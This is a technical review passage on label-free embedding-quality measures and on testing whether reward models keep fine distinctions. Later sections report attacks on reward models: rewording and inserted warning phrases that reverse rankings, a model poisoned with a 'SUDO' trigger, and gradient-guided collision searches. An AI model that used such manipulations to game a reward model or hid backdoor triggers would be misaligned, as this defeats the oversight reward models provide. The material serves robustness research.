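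Much of this advantage came from the altered views rather than the formula. RankMe computed on altered views had a correlation of 0.75 and selected an equally accurate model. When Thilak and colleagues varied all the settings at random, RankMe on altered views had the highest correlation, at 0.90, compared with 0.84 for LiDAR and 0.83 for ordinary RankMe. These figures for LiDAR and for RankMe on altered views come from the network trained by gradient descent. Both measures did worse on that network's slow copy when one setting was varied at a time.

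### Self-Cluster

Tsitsulin and colleagues introduced Self-Cluster, which compares the embeddings with random directions. If q is the average squared cosine similarity between two different inputs, their formula simplifies to

Self-Cluster = (q − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d).

(The published version omits a square that it needs to reach its stated maximum.) If the embeddings are spread evenly over all directions, q is about 1/d and the score is about 0. If they all lie on one line through the origin, the score is 1.

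Squaring makes opposite vectors count as identical, and it allows a few well-placed clusters to produce a perfect score of 0. In the earlier example of inputs at the four corners of a square, half the pairs have a squared similarity of 1 and the rest have 0, so q is 0.5 and the score is 0. A shared mean raises the score. In a text encoder with an average cosine similarity of 0.72, q is at least 0.52, so the score is high even if the embeddings are well spread around their mean.

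Computing every pairwise similarity is slow, so Tsitsulin and colleagues left Self-Cluster out of their tests on the full ImageNet training set. Arputharaj and colleagues avoid the problem with the identity ‖XXᵀ‖ = ‖XᵀX‖, where X contains the rescaled embeddings and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For 1.28 million images and 2,048 coordinates, this replaces a matrix of 1.6 trillion numbers with one of 4.2 million. They also tested diffusion spectral entropy, a more elaborate measure based on pairwise distances. With default settings, its correlation with Self-Cluster was about −0.999, so it added almost no information.

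### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of embeddings is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on the surface where they lie, even if that surface is curved. The TwoNN estimator uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each embedding to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In one dimension the second neighbour is often much farther away than the first. In many dimensions the two distances are usually almost equal. If the embeddings are evenly spread within each small neighbourhood, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ has the density Dμ^(−(D+1)), where D is the intrinsic dimension. The maximum-likelihood estimate is

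D = N / Σᵢ ln μᵢ.

An average ln μ of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and an average of 0.05 gives 20.

The estimate does not depend on the scale of the embeddings, so it can't reveal that they have all shrunk towards one point. If two embeddings are identical, r₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined. According to Arputharaj and colleagues, the estimator also moderately underestimates the true dimension when it is above 20. They averaged the estimate over batches, and it typically varied by 7.6 per cent between batches.

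### Why low intrinsic dimension can accompany high effective rank

Effective rank counts the directions that the embeddings extend into, while intrinsic dimension counts the ways of moving along their surface. A single curve can have a very high effective rank. Suppose an encoder represents an angle t by the 100 coordinates

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t).

If t is uniform over the full circle, all 100 coordinates have the same variance and no two are correlated, so the effective rank is 100. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because t alone determines the position.

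A linear classifier benefits from the extra directions. A weighted sum of these coordinates can rise and fall up to 50 times as t goes around the circle, so the classifier can pick out many separate stretches of the curve. If the encoder used only (cos t, sin t), the effective rank would be 2 and every weighted sum would rise and fall just once.

An encoder that discards irrelevant details can have a low intrinsic dimension and still give a classifier many directions to use. A low effective rank, by contrast, is a warning sign because it leaves the classifier with few directions. But a low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee a good encoder. An encoder that recorded only the brightness of a photograph would have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and be useless for recognising objects.

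Researchers therefore interpret intrinsic dimension in opposite ways. Arputharaj and colleagues associate a lower value with better accuracy, while Almpanakis and Kreshuk treat a higher value as evidence that IConE reduces collapse in small batches. Both interpretations can be right, because intrinsic dimension does not show whether the lost dimensions are nuisances, as they may be in the first case, or information that training failed to capture, as they may be in the second.

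### Sample size, projector and layer

A sample of N embeddings cannot vary along more than N directions, or N − 1 after centring, so a batch of 256 is too small to measure an effective rank of 1,000. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 inputs and found that 10,000 were enough to reach more than 95 per cent of the final value for outputs with 2,048 coordinates. Tsitsulin and colleagues found that RankMe and stable rank needed 8,192 ImageNet images to come within about 10 per cent of their values on the full training set, while α-ReQ needed 32,768. RankMe was always too low on small samples, so comparing one encoder on 1,000 inputs with another on 10,000 would favour the second.

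These measures can also depend on whether they are computed at the encoder's output or the projector's. In Sun and colleagues' world models, the projector's output looked much less collapsed than the encoder's. Garrido and colleagues compute RankMe at the projector's output to predict the accuracy of the encoder's output, and in their models the accuracy of the two outputs rose together. Arputharaj and colleagues use the encoder's output because developers who publish a model usually leave out the projector.

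A projector can also inflate the rank. When Garrido and colleagues trained encoders with 2,048 coordinates and projectors with 8,192, RankMe at the projector's output sometimes exceeded 2,048. A nonlinear projector can bend a surface into new directions, as in the example of the curve, but it cannot add information, so they capped RankMe at 2,048.

A measurement at the last layer gives little information about the earlier ones. *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* tested how well a linear classifier could identify ten chemical groups, such as hydroxyl and amino groups, from each layer of a nine-layer molecular encoder. The first layer gave the highest accuracy for all ten. Someone who measured only the last layer could conclude that the encoder had lost distinctions that are still easy to recover from its earlier layers.

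### A comparison of 260 vision models

Arputharaj and colleagues tested whether these measures predict how useful a model's embeddings are. For each of 260 pretrained vision models, they fitted a linear classifier to the encoder's output on each of six datasets. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contain images of everyday objects, Food-101 and Flowers-102 require finer distinctions, Places-365 contains scenes, and EuroSAT contains satellite images. The table shows the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between each measure and the classifier's accuracy. Brackets mark values that were not statistically significant. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one.

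| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.76 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| RankMe | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.38 | (0.09) | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Stable rank | 0.23 | (0.10) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.26 |
| Condition number | 0.33 | (0.16) | 0.27 | (0.15) | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Self-Cluster | (−0.18) | (−0.09) | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.27 | (0.09) |

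Intrinsic dimension was the only measure with a significant correlation on all six datasets, although the correlation was weak on scenes and satellite images. Most of the models had ImageNet in their training data, so the ImageNet results deserve less weight.

The condition number did best on EuroSAT, but its correlations have an unexpected sign. A high condition number means that some directions are close to disappearing, which should make an embedding worse, not better. Arputharaj and colleagues trace the result mainly to their solver. They computed the classifier's weights with the formula

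W = (XᵀX + 0.001 I)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where Y contains the correct classes, and the condition number affects how this inverse behaves. When they instead gave each test image the label of its nearest neighbour, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.04 on four datasets. It remained at 0.19 on Flowers-102 and 0.33 on EuroSAT, so the solver may not explain everything.

Intrinsic dimension predicted nearest-neighbour accuracy about as well as it predicted linear accuracy. Self-Cluster predicted nearest-neighbour accuracy (correlations from −0.36 to −0.60) much better than linear accuracy, probably because Self-Cluster and the nearest-neighbour test both rely on cosine similarity.

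α-ReQ gave no consistent result. On Flowers-102, its correlation with accuracy changed from 0.32 to −0.29 depending on which part of the spectrum the researchers fitted the line to. They see no clear theoretical reason to prefer one range over another.

### Differences by architecture and training

RankMe did much better within a single type of network. Its correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 for RegNets, 0.55 to 0.84 for ResNets, 0.36 to 0.82 for ConvNeXts, and 0.18 to 0.65 for vision transformers. A measure can work within each group and fail when the groups are combined. Suppose two models of one type have RankMe values of 100 and 200 and accuracies of 70 and 80 per cent, while two of another type have values of 1,000 and 2,000 and accuracies of 60 and 75 per cent. Within each type, the model with the higher RankMe value is more accurate, but the rank correlation across all four models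 is zero.

Some of RankMe's success within a network type may come from network size. Larger networks tend to be more accurate, and they often have wider embeddings, which allow a higher RankMe. When RankMe was divided by the number of coordinates, its correlations with accuracy for RegNets ranged from −0.83 to 0.12. Intrinsic dimension did better in a related test by Arputharaj and colleagues, where it still predicted accuracy on every dataset except Places-365 after they controlled for the number of parameters. But it was unreliable for ResNets, with significant correlations only on ImageNet and Flowers-102.

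The type of training also made a large difference. The table shows the range of correlations with linear accuracy across the six datasets and the number of datasets on which the correlation was significant.

| Measure | 32 self-supervised models | 209 supervised models |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.88 to 0.28 (5 of 6) | −0.66 to −0.11 (3 of 6) |
| RankMe | −0.18 to 0.62 (2 of 6) | 0.18 to 0.52 (5 of 6) |
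| Stable rank | 0.37 to 0.89 (6 of 6) | −0.28 to 0.36 (3 of 6) |
| Self-Cluster | −0.91 to −0.25 (5 of 6) | −0.15 to 0.09 (0 of 6) |

Many self-supervised methods explicitly spread embeddings out, so poorly spread embeddings can be a sign that training went badly. Training on labels does not explicitly spread them out. Many supervised vision transformers had Self-Cluster scores close to 1, and the scores did not predict their accuracy. A large mean shared by all the embeddings could produce such scores even if no embeddings had merged.

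The results for supervised models also conflict with earlier ones. Tsitsulin and colleagues tested more than 1,000 image classifiers and found that stable rank predicted ImageNet accuracy while RankMe did not. In the newer comparison, the correlation on ImageNet was 0.24 for RankMe and a non-significant 0.08 for stable rank. The two studies used different sets of models, which may explain the conflict.

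### Monitoring a run and choosing a model

These measures are most useful for monitoring a single training run, because the architecture, training objective, layer and formula stay the same and the developer can use the same inputs each time. A sudden fall in effective rank is then a good reason to investigate. Effective rank ignores scale, so it helps to record the standard deviations of the coordinates as well. Comparing the run with a reference run makes a fall easier to interpret, as in Sun and colleagues' paired test for rank drops.

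A measure can rise without the encoder improving. In Thilak and colleagues' I-JEPA runs, the rank of the embeddings, as measured by RankMe, rose early in training and then fell quickly. Accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank, so RankMe would have been a poor guide to when to stop training. LiDAR started low and rose steadily, following accuracy more closely.

It is also reasonable, with some risk, to use these measures to choose between settings of one training method. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models with five methods. On ImageNet, models selected using RankMe trailed those selected using labels by less than half a percentage point on average. The gap was sometimes larger. When they used RankMe to set the strength of VICReg's covariance term, the resulting model scored 51.1 per cent at identifying car models, compared with 55.7 for the setting chosen with ImageNet labels.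 α-ReQ had worse failures. Using it to select the weight decay for SimCLR gave an ImageNet accuracy of 32.3 per cent, compared with 68.3 when selecting with RankMe.

These measures are weak tools for ranking unrelated models. If intrinsic dimension and accuracy roughly follow a joint Gaussian distribution, their correlations imply that using intrinsic dimension to choose between two models would identify the better one 56 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Garrido and colleagues, who introduced RankMe, advise against using it to compare different training methods.

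There is less evidence outside vision, where the direction of a correlation can change. Tsitsulin and colleagues removed links from graphs, such as networks of citations between papers, and computed an embedding for each node. They correlated each measure with the accuracy of a classifier that used the embeddings. RankMe's average correlation with accuracy was 0.45 when they removed links at random, but −0.47 when they removed links while keeping the graph connected. For Self-Cluster, the averages were 0.55 and 0.60, so more clustering went with higher accuracy, the opposite of the pattern in self-supervised vision models.

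*Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2025) proposes the measure Persistence, which links embeddings within a given distance of each other and adds up how long features such as clusters and loops last as that distance grows. Persistence ranked first or second among label-free measures on financial, user-behaviour and recommendation data. The paper leaves tests on images and language to future work.

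## Testing whether particular differences survive

Effective rank hardly changes when an encoder loses a single direction. If an encoder uses 512 directions equally, removing one lowers the effective rank only to 511, and the same is true of RankMe when the embeddings have a mean of zero. If that direction alone recorded whether an answer followed the user's instruction, the encoder would now give the same vector to two answers that differed only in whether they followed it, but effective rank would have fallen by just 0.2 per cent. The drop is smaller if the lost direction had little variance. With a variance of 0.01 in that direction and 1 in each of the other 511, the effective rank falls from 511.06 to 511.

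A developer who needs a model to preserve a particular distinction has to test for it directly. The test compares minimal pairs, which differ only in that distinction, with paraphrases, which differ only in wording.

### Building the pairs

The developer first names the difference precisely enough that two people would agree on whether an answer has it. "Follows instructions" is too broad, but "gives as many examples as the prompt asks for" is specific enough. For each of many prompts on different topics, the developer then needs three answers:

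- a, which gives the right number of examples;
- b, which is the same text with one example added or removed;
- a′, which gives the same examples as a in other words.

Answers a and b form the minimal pair, and a and a′ form the paraphrase pair. People should check that a is better than b and that a′ is as good as a.

The pairs should not contain a shortcut. If every prompt asks for three examples and every wrong answer gives four, the wrong answer is always longer, and a model that records only length will pass the test. The developer can prevent this by asking for three examples in half the prompts and four in the other half, and using answers of both lengths with each prompt. Length alone then does not indicate which answer is right.

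The test also needs enough pairs. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for examining reward models that includes small tests for biases such as sycophancy. The tests use Cohen's d, which is an average difference divided by a standard deviation. With two pairs for sycophancy, d was −5.82 for one reward model and −11.92 for another, and with a single pair for repetition it was infinite. In such small samples the standard deviation can be tiny by chance, and Nadaf treats the results as only a rough indication. With 200 pairs, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

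### Comparing distances

The next step is to compute the ratio

R = average ‖φ(x,a) − φ(x,b)‖ / average ‖φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′)‖,

using the vector that the score head receives, in the number format used in practice. If R is close to zero, the difference that matters moves the representation far less than a change of wording does, which suggests a near-collision.

A low ratio is a reason to suspect collapse but doesn't prove it, because a head can give more weight to the coordinates that record the difference, as Cao's reweighting did for negation. A high ratio can also mislead, because changing the number of examples changes the length of the answer, and the distance may reflect only the change in length.

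### Training a probe

A simple probe, trained on the frozen representations, predicts which answer in a minimal pair is right from the difference between the two vectors:

P(a is right) = σ(v·(φ(x,a) − φ(x,b))).

Subtracting the vectors removes much of what the answers share, such as their topic. The formula matches that of a Bradley-Terry reward model with a linear head v. If the probe succeeds, its weights are a score head that ranks these pairs correctly.

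The developer trains the probe on some topics and tests it on others, keeping all the answers to one prompt on the same side of the split. Accuracy on the training examples proves very little, because a linear classifier with d weights and a constant term can fit any labels on d + 1 points unless the points are arranged in a special way. With 4,096 coordinates, for example, it can perfectly fit random labels on 4,097 examples.

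Shuffling the labels provides a further control. The developer randomly chooses which answer in each pair counts as right, in both the training and test topics, and retrains the probe. Accuracy on the test topics should then be about 50 per cent. A clearly higher figure points to a mistake, such as the same pair appearing in both sets. After 99 shuffles, a probe trained on the real labels would be more accurate than all the shuffled ones by chance only once in 100 times. Training a probe on answer length alone also helps. If that probe is just as accurate, the original may be detecting only length.

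### Comparing the scores

Finally, the developer compares the reward gap r(x,a) − r(x,b) with the gap between paraphrases. The table illustrates this with invented figures for three reward models.

| Measurement | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance, minimal pairs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Average distance, paraphrases | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe accuracy on new topics (%) | 96 | 95 | 51 |
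| Probe accuracy with shuffled labels (%) | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Average score gap, minimal pairs | 1.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Average size of score gap, paraphrases | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Right answer scores higher (%) | 94 | 52 | 50 |

Model 1 records the number of examples and uses it. In Model 2, the probe succeeds but the score hardly changes, so the score head is the likely cause. Training a new head on comparisons that depend on the number of examples may be enough to correct it. In Model 3, the probe fails, and if several other kinds of probe also fail, the encoder is the likely cause. A new head would then help little, and the developer would have to retrain the encoder. Probing earlier layers can show whether the encoder never recorded the difference or recorded it and lost it in a later layer.

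Trying more than one kind of probe is important. Suppose one coordinate of φ is 1 when the prompt asks for four examples and −1 when it asks for three, and another is 1 when the answer gives four and −1 when it gives three. The answer is right when the product of the two coordinates is 1. A linear probe gets 50 per cent, although the two coordinates contain all the information needed, and a small nonlinear network can get 100 per cent. A linear score head would fail for the same reason, so a nonlinear head could correct the problem without changing the encoder.

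### Errors that came from the score head

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, provides a real case in which a new head made better use of an existing encoder. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, took the encoder of a Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B and froze it. They trained 19 linear heads on it, each predicting a separate rating, such as correctness, verbosity or safety. A small network then chooses how much weight each rating gets for a given prompt:

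r(x,y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(φ(x)) (wᵢ·φ(x,y) − λᵢ r_verbosity(x,y)).

wᵢ is the weight vector of head i, and gᵢ is the head's weight for the prompt. The λᵢ term removes the correlation between each rating and verbosity. The table shows accuracy on four categories of RewardBench.

| Category | Original head (%) | New heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Harder chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
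| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |

No head can separate answers that the encoder represents identically, so the gains must come from differences the encoder had already preserved. Merged representations could still explain some of the remaining errors, especially on the harder chat pairs, where ArmoRM gets almost a quarter wrong.

Tracing an error to a particular layer is harder. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so with a linear head the score is a sum of contributions from every layer. Nadaf computed these contributions for ArmoRM and for a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The score gap between two answers reached half its final size about 90 per cent of the way through the layers in the Skywork model, and between 64 and 78 per cent of the way on average in ArmoRM, depending on the kind of comparison.

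A layer can contribute heavily to the score without having created the distinction. Nadaf also ran the Skywork model on the better answer while replacing one component's output with its output for the worse answer. In a pair that tested helpfulness, the last MLP contributed 5.60 to the score gap, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the first MLP's output changed the score by 30.31. Across components, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM. These averages come from only three pairs per model, so the exact values mean little, but they are reason enough not to use contributions instead of replacement tests.

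### Benchmarks for subtle errors and rewrites

Several public benchmarks apply parts of this procedure on a larger scale. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with one that contains a small error and presents both in several styles, so a model may have to compare an attractively formatted wrong answer with a plain correct one. The reward models that Xie and colleagues trained scored below 60 per cent on it. reWordBench rewrites inputs from RewardBench in ways that should not change which answer is better. In most of RewardBench 2, a model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. It also has a "ties" category for questions with several equally good answers.

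*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports RewardBench 2 results for two models from Skywork's second series and for Beaver, an older model trained for safety.

| Category | Skywork V2, Llama 8B (%) | Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B (%) | Beaver 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 98.0 | 96.4 | 24.6 |
| Safety | 95.1 | 92.0 | 35.1 |
| Ties | 86.3 | 84.3 | 15.7 |
| Factuality | 80.8 | 76.6 | 24.6 |
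| Mathematics | 76.5 | 73.2 | 36.1 |
| Precise instruction following | 61.2 | 45.0 | 24.4 |
| Overall | 87.0 | 83.0 | 27.8 |

The overall score hides the weakest category. The Llama-based model scores 87.0 overall but fails almost two in five questions on precise instruction following, the category closest to the counting example. Its overall score is also higher than the unweighted average of the six categories, 83.0, presumably because categories with more questions count for more. Similarly, ArmoRM averages 89.0 on RewardBench but scores only 76.8 on harder chat.

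Each category score averages over many distinctions. A model that handles word limits well but ignores requests for a particular format might still score 60 per cent on instruction following. Accuracy also doesn't measure consistency. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly both before and after someone rewrites them. If ten correct rankings became wrong and ten wrong ones became correct, a fifth of its preferences changed while its accuracy stayed the same.

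*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also measured how easily a rewrite can reverse a ranking, starting from pairs that a model had ranked correctly. One attack identified the five tokens in each answer that most affected the scores and used GPT-4o to reword the text at those points, with instructions to keep the meaning. It repeated this until the ranking reversed, up to 15 times. A simpler attack added a warning to the better answer, such as "this response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one. The table shows the share of correct rankings that each attack reversed on comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

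| Reward model | Initial accuracy (%) | Reversed by rewording (%) | Reversed by added phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 61.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 63.8 | 37.8 | 33.1 |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0 | 53.2 | 76.0 |

These results come from a deliberate search, so ordinary paraphrases would reverse fewer rankings. The added phrases are also a doubtful test of stability, because a person might reasonably prefer an answer without a warning that it is misleading, and then the reversal isn't an error.

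In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The models also favored the styles of particular language models and answers in a certain order. In *Reward Auditor* (2025), Zang, Wei and colleagues tested whether ten kinds of alteration shift the whole distribution of a model's confidence in its preferences, instead of counting only reversed rankings. Most models had a distinct pattern of weaknesses, and changes of style caused more trouble than more tightly controlled alterations. The models were robust in objective subjects but fragile in subjective ones.

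With so many tests, some will falsely indicate a weakness by chance. If ten independent tests each have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a sound model has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of failing at least one. *Reward Auditor* corrects for this.

Subtle errors test whether a model treats different answers as the same. Harmless rewrites test for the opposite fault, in which the model reverses its ranking because it treats equivalent answers as different. An encoder that maps every answer to the same embedding would pass every rewrite test, because all its scores would be equal. Training a reward model only to ignore rewrites could therefore encourage it to treat answers with important differences as the same.

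### Detecting unstable preferences with sparse autoencoders

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tried to recognise reversed rankings from the reward model's internal vectors. The method passes each answer's hidden states at layer 12 through a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. It averages each feature over the answer's tokens and takes the absolute difference between the two answers in the pair. A small network then learns to tell original pairs from altered pairs whose ranking had reversed.

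The table shows the detector's accuracy for the Llama-based Skywork model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, where guessing gives about 50 per cent. The baseline is the same kind of network trained on averaged hidden states.

| Test pairs | Hidden states (%) | Autoencoder features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded by GPT-4o, as in training | 50.9 | 94.6 |
| Reworded by Claude | 53.5 | 72.5 |
| Added phrases, as in training | 68.9 | 93.9 |
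| New added phrases | 54.9 | 83.1 |

The autoencoder computes its features from the hidden states, so the information must have been there too. Averaging the hidden states over tokens can remove it before the probe is applied. For example, if one coordinate is 1 and −1 at the two tokens of one answer and 0 at both tokens of another, both averages are 0. The autoencoder sets negative values to zero before the averaging, so a feature that copies this coordinate averages 0.5 for the first answer and 0 for the second. Someone who probed only the averaged hidden states could have concluded that the reward model did not represent the difference.

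The fall to 72.5 per cent with a different rewriter suggests that the detector had partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. Adjusting the detector's threshold to the new rewriter would recover some of this drop, since the detector still scored a reversed pair higher than an original pair 89.6 per cent of the time. A useful control would be to test the detector on reworded pairs whose ranking had not reversed. If it flagged those too, it would be detecting rewritten text rather than unstable preferences.

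Features that reveal a reversal may not cause it, so the paper suppressed the 200 features that rose most in altered pairs and checked how many rankings recovered. The reward model it tested had learned from poisoned data to reverse its preferences whenever "SUDO" appeared in the prompt. When this trigger word caused the reversals, suppressing the selected features restored 95.1 per cent of the rankings, against 14.1 per cent for 200 random features. For reversals caused by rewording, the figures were 35.4 and 34.8 per cent. The selected features therefore explain the effect of the trigger word much better than the effect of rewording.

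A second method uses all the features to train a correction to the score. For the Llama-based Skywork model, it restored 81.3 per cent of rankings reversed by added phrases but only 20.5 per cent of those reversed by rewording. The version for rewording also made 6.2 per cent of the originally correct rankings wrong. Both methods use vectors from layer 12, so they do not show what survives in the final vector that the score head receives.

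### An audit of ArmoRM's 19 heads

An informal audit posted on an online forum tested whether each of ArmoRM's heads measures the quality it is named after. The auditor counted a head as valid if it ranked the preferred answer higher in at least 65 per cent of pairs and passed two further statistical checks. Only one head was valid on 800 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate human ratings for five qualities.

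The most informative test used approximately minimal pairs from HelpSteer2, in which one rating differed by at least two points and each of the others by at most one. The table shows how often the matching head gave the higher-rated answer the higher score.

| Head | Anthropic's comparisons (%) | HelpSteer2, one rating varied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 39.0 | 95.0 |
| Complexity | 38.0 | 85.7 |
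| Coherence | 46.9 | 67.1 |
| Helpfulness | 42.9 | 67.0 |
| Correctness | 44.5 | 64.5 |

A verbosity head can measure length perfectly and still score 39 per cent on Anthropic's comparisons if annotators usually prefer the shorter answer, so the low scores there do not show that the heads are faulty. On the controlled pairs, verbosity and complexity clearly survive in the representation, though the result for complexity comes from only 35 pairs. The helpfulness head is less specific. On pairs that varied helpfulness, four other heads scored higher than it did, at 71 or 72 per cent.

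A serious problem with the rest of the audit is that some results may belong to different heads from the ones named. It reports results for heads called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but Wang and colleagues list no such heads, and their only readability head is for computer code. The five heads in the table do match the published list, but their test is not fully independent because Wang and colleagues trained them on ratings of the same five qualities in HelpSteer, the earlier dataset in the series.

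The auditor also trained linear probes to predict whether each head's score was above its median, with accuracies from 74 to 92 per cent. This test is close to circular because each score is a linear function of the representation, so the head's own weights would make a perfect probe. The accuracy fell short of 100 per cent at least partly because the auditor had first compressed the vectors from 4,096 coordinates to 50. The probes show that the scores can be computed from the representation, but not that the scores measure what their names suggest.

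Many of the heads gave strongly correlated scores although their weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, and the auditor concluded that the encoder mixes the qualities together. For two linear heads, the covariance of the scores is

wᵢᵀ C wⱼ,

where C is the covariance matrix of the representations. Take weight vectors of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, and coordinates with variances of 100 and 1. The covariance of the scores is 99 and each has a variance of 101, so their correlation is 0.98. The encoder has not merged anything in this example, since the two scores together determine both coordinates. The correlation may simply mean that answers which are good in one respect are usually good in others.

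### Searching for collisions

Minimal pairs test only the differences that someone has thought of. An adversarial search looks for collisions automatically, by altering one or both answers until their representations are as close as possible. With y for a good answer and y′ for a bad one, it tries to minimise

D(y,y′) = ‖φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)‖,

on the condition that y stays good and y′ stays bad. Without that condition, the search could simply turn y′ into a copy of y.

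For images, the search can follow the gradient and change every pixel slightly, as in Jacobsen and colleagues' experiment on ResNet-152. Text is harder because tokens cannot change gradually. The gradient still gives an estimate of what a replacement would do. If a token has the input vector e and its replacement has e′, D changes by approximately

(e′ − e)·∇D,

where ∇D is the gradient of D with respect to e. The search tries the most promising replacements, recomputes D and repeats. The rewording procedure in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* works in a similar way, but it looks for a reversed score and uses a language model to keep the text natural. Replacing the score gap with the distance D would turn it into a search for collisions.

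When a search succeeds, anyone can check the result by running the encoder on the two answers. The distance also limits how far any linear head u can separate their scores:

|r(x,y) − r(x,y′)| ≤ ‖u‖ D(y,y′).

A person still has to confirm that one answer is better than the other. Finding a collision also does not show how often collisions matter, because the example may be so unnatural that a policy would never produce it.

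A failed search is much weaker evidence, because it covers a tiny share of the possibilities. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10³³ ways to replace five tokens in a 100-token answer. The gradient estimate can also be wrong for large changes, and the search can get stuck where no single replacement reduces the distance but a combination of two would.

Random testing can also miss rare collisions. If n independent pairs contain no collision, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 pairs, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 collisions in ten million comparisons. The bound applies only to pairs drawn in the same way. Nikolaou and colleagues tested billions of pairs, but mostly of natural text, so their results may not carry over to the outputs of a policy in training, which moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

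Failed probes are weak evidence for a different reason. Let ℓ be a probe's average loss −ln p on new examples, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. If the two labels are equally common, the information that the representation carries about the label satisfies

I(label; φ) ≥ ln 2 − ℓ,

apart from sampling error. A probe with a loss of 0.20 shows that the representation holds at least 0.49 of the 0.69 nats needed to determine the label. A probe that does no better than guessing has a loss of about 0.69, which shows only that the information is at least zero. A better probe could still find all of it.
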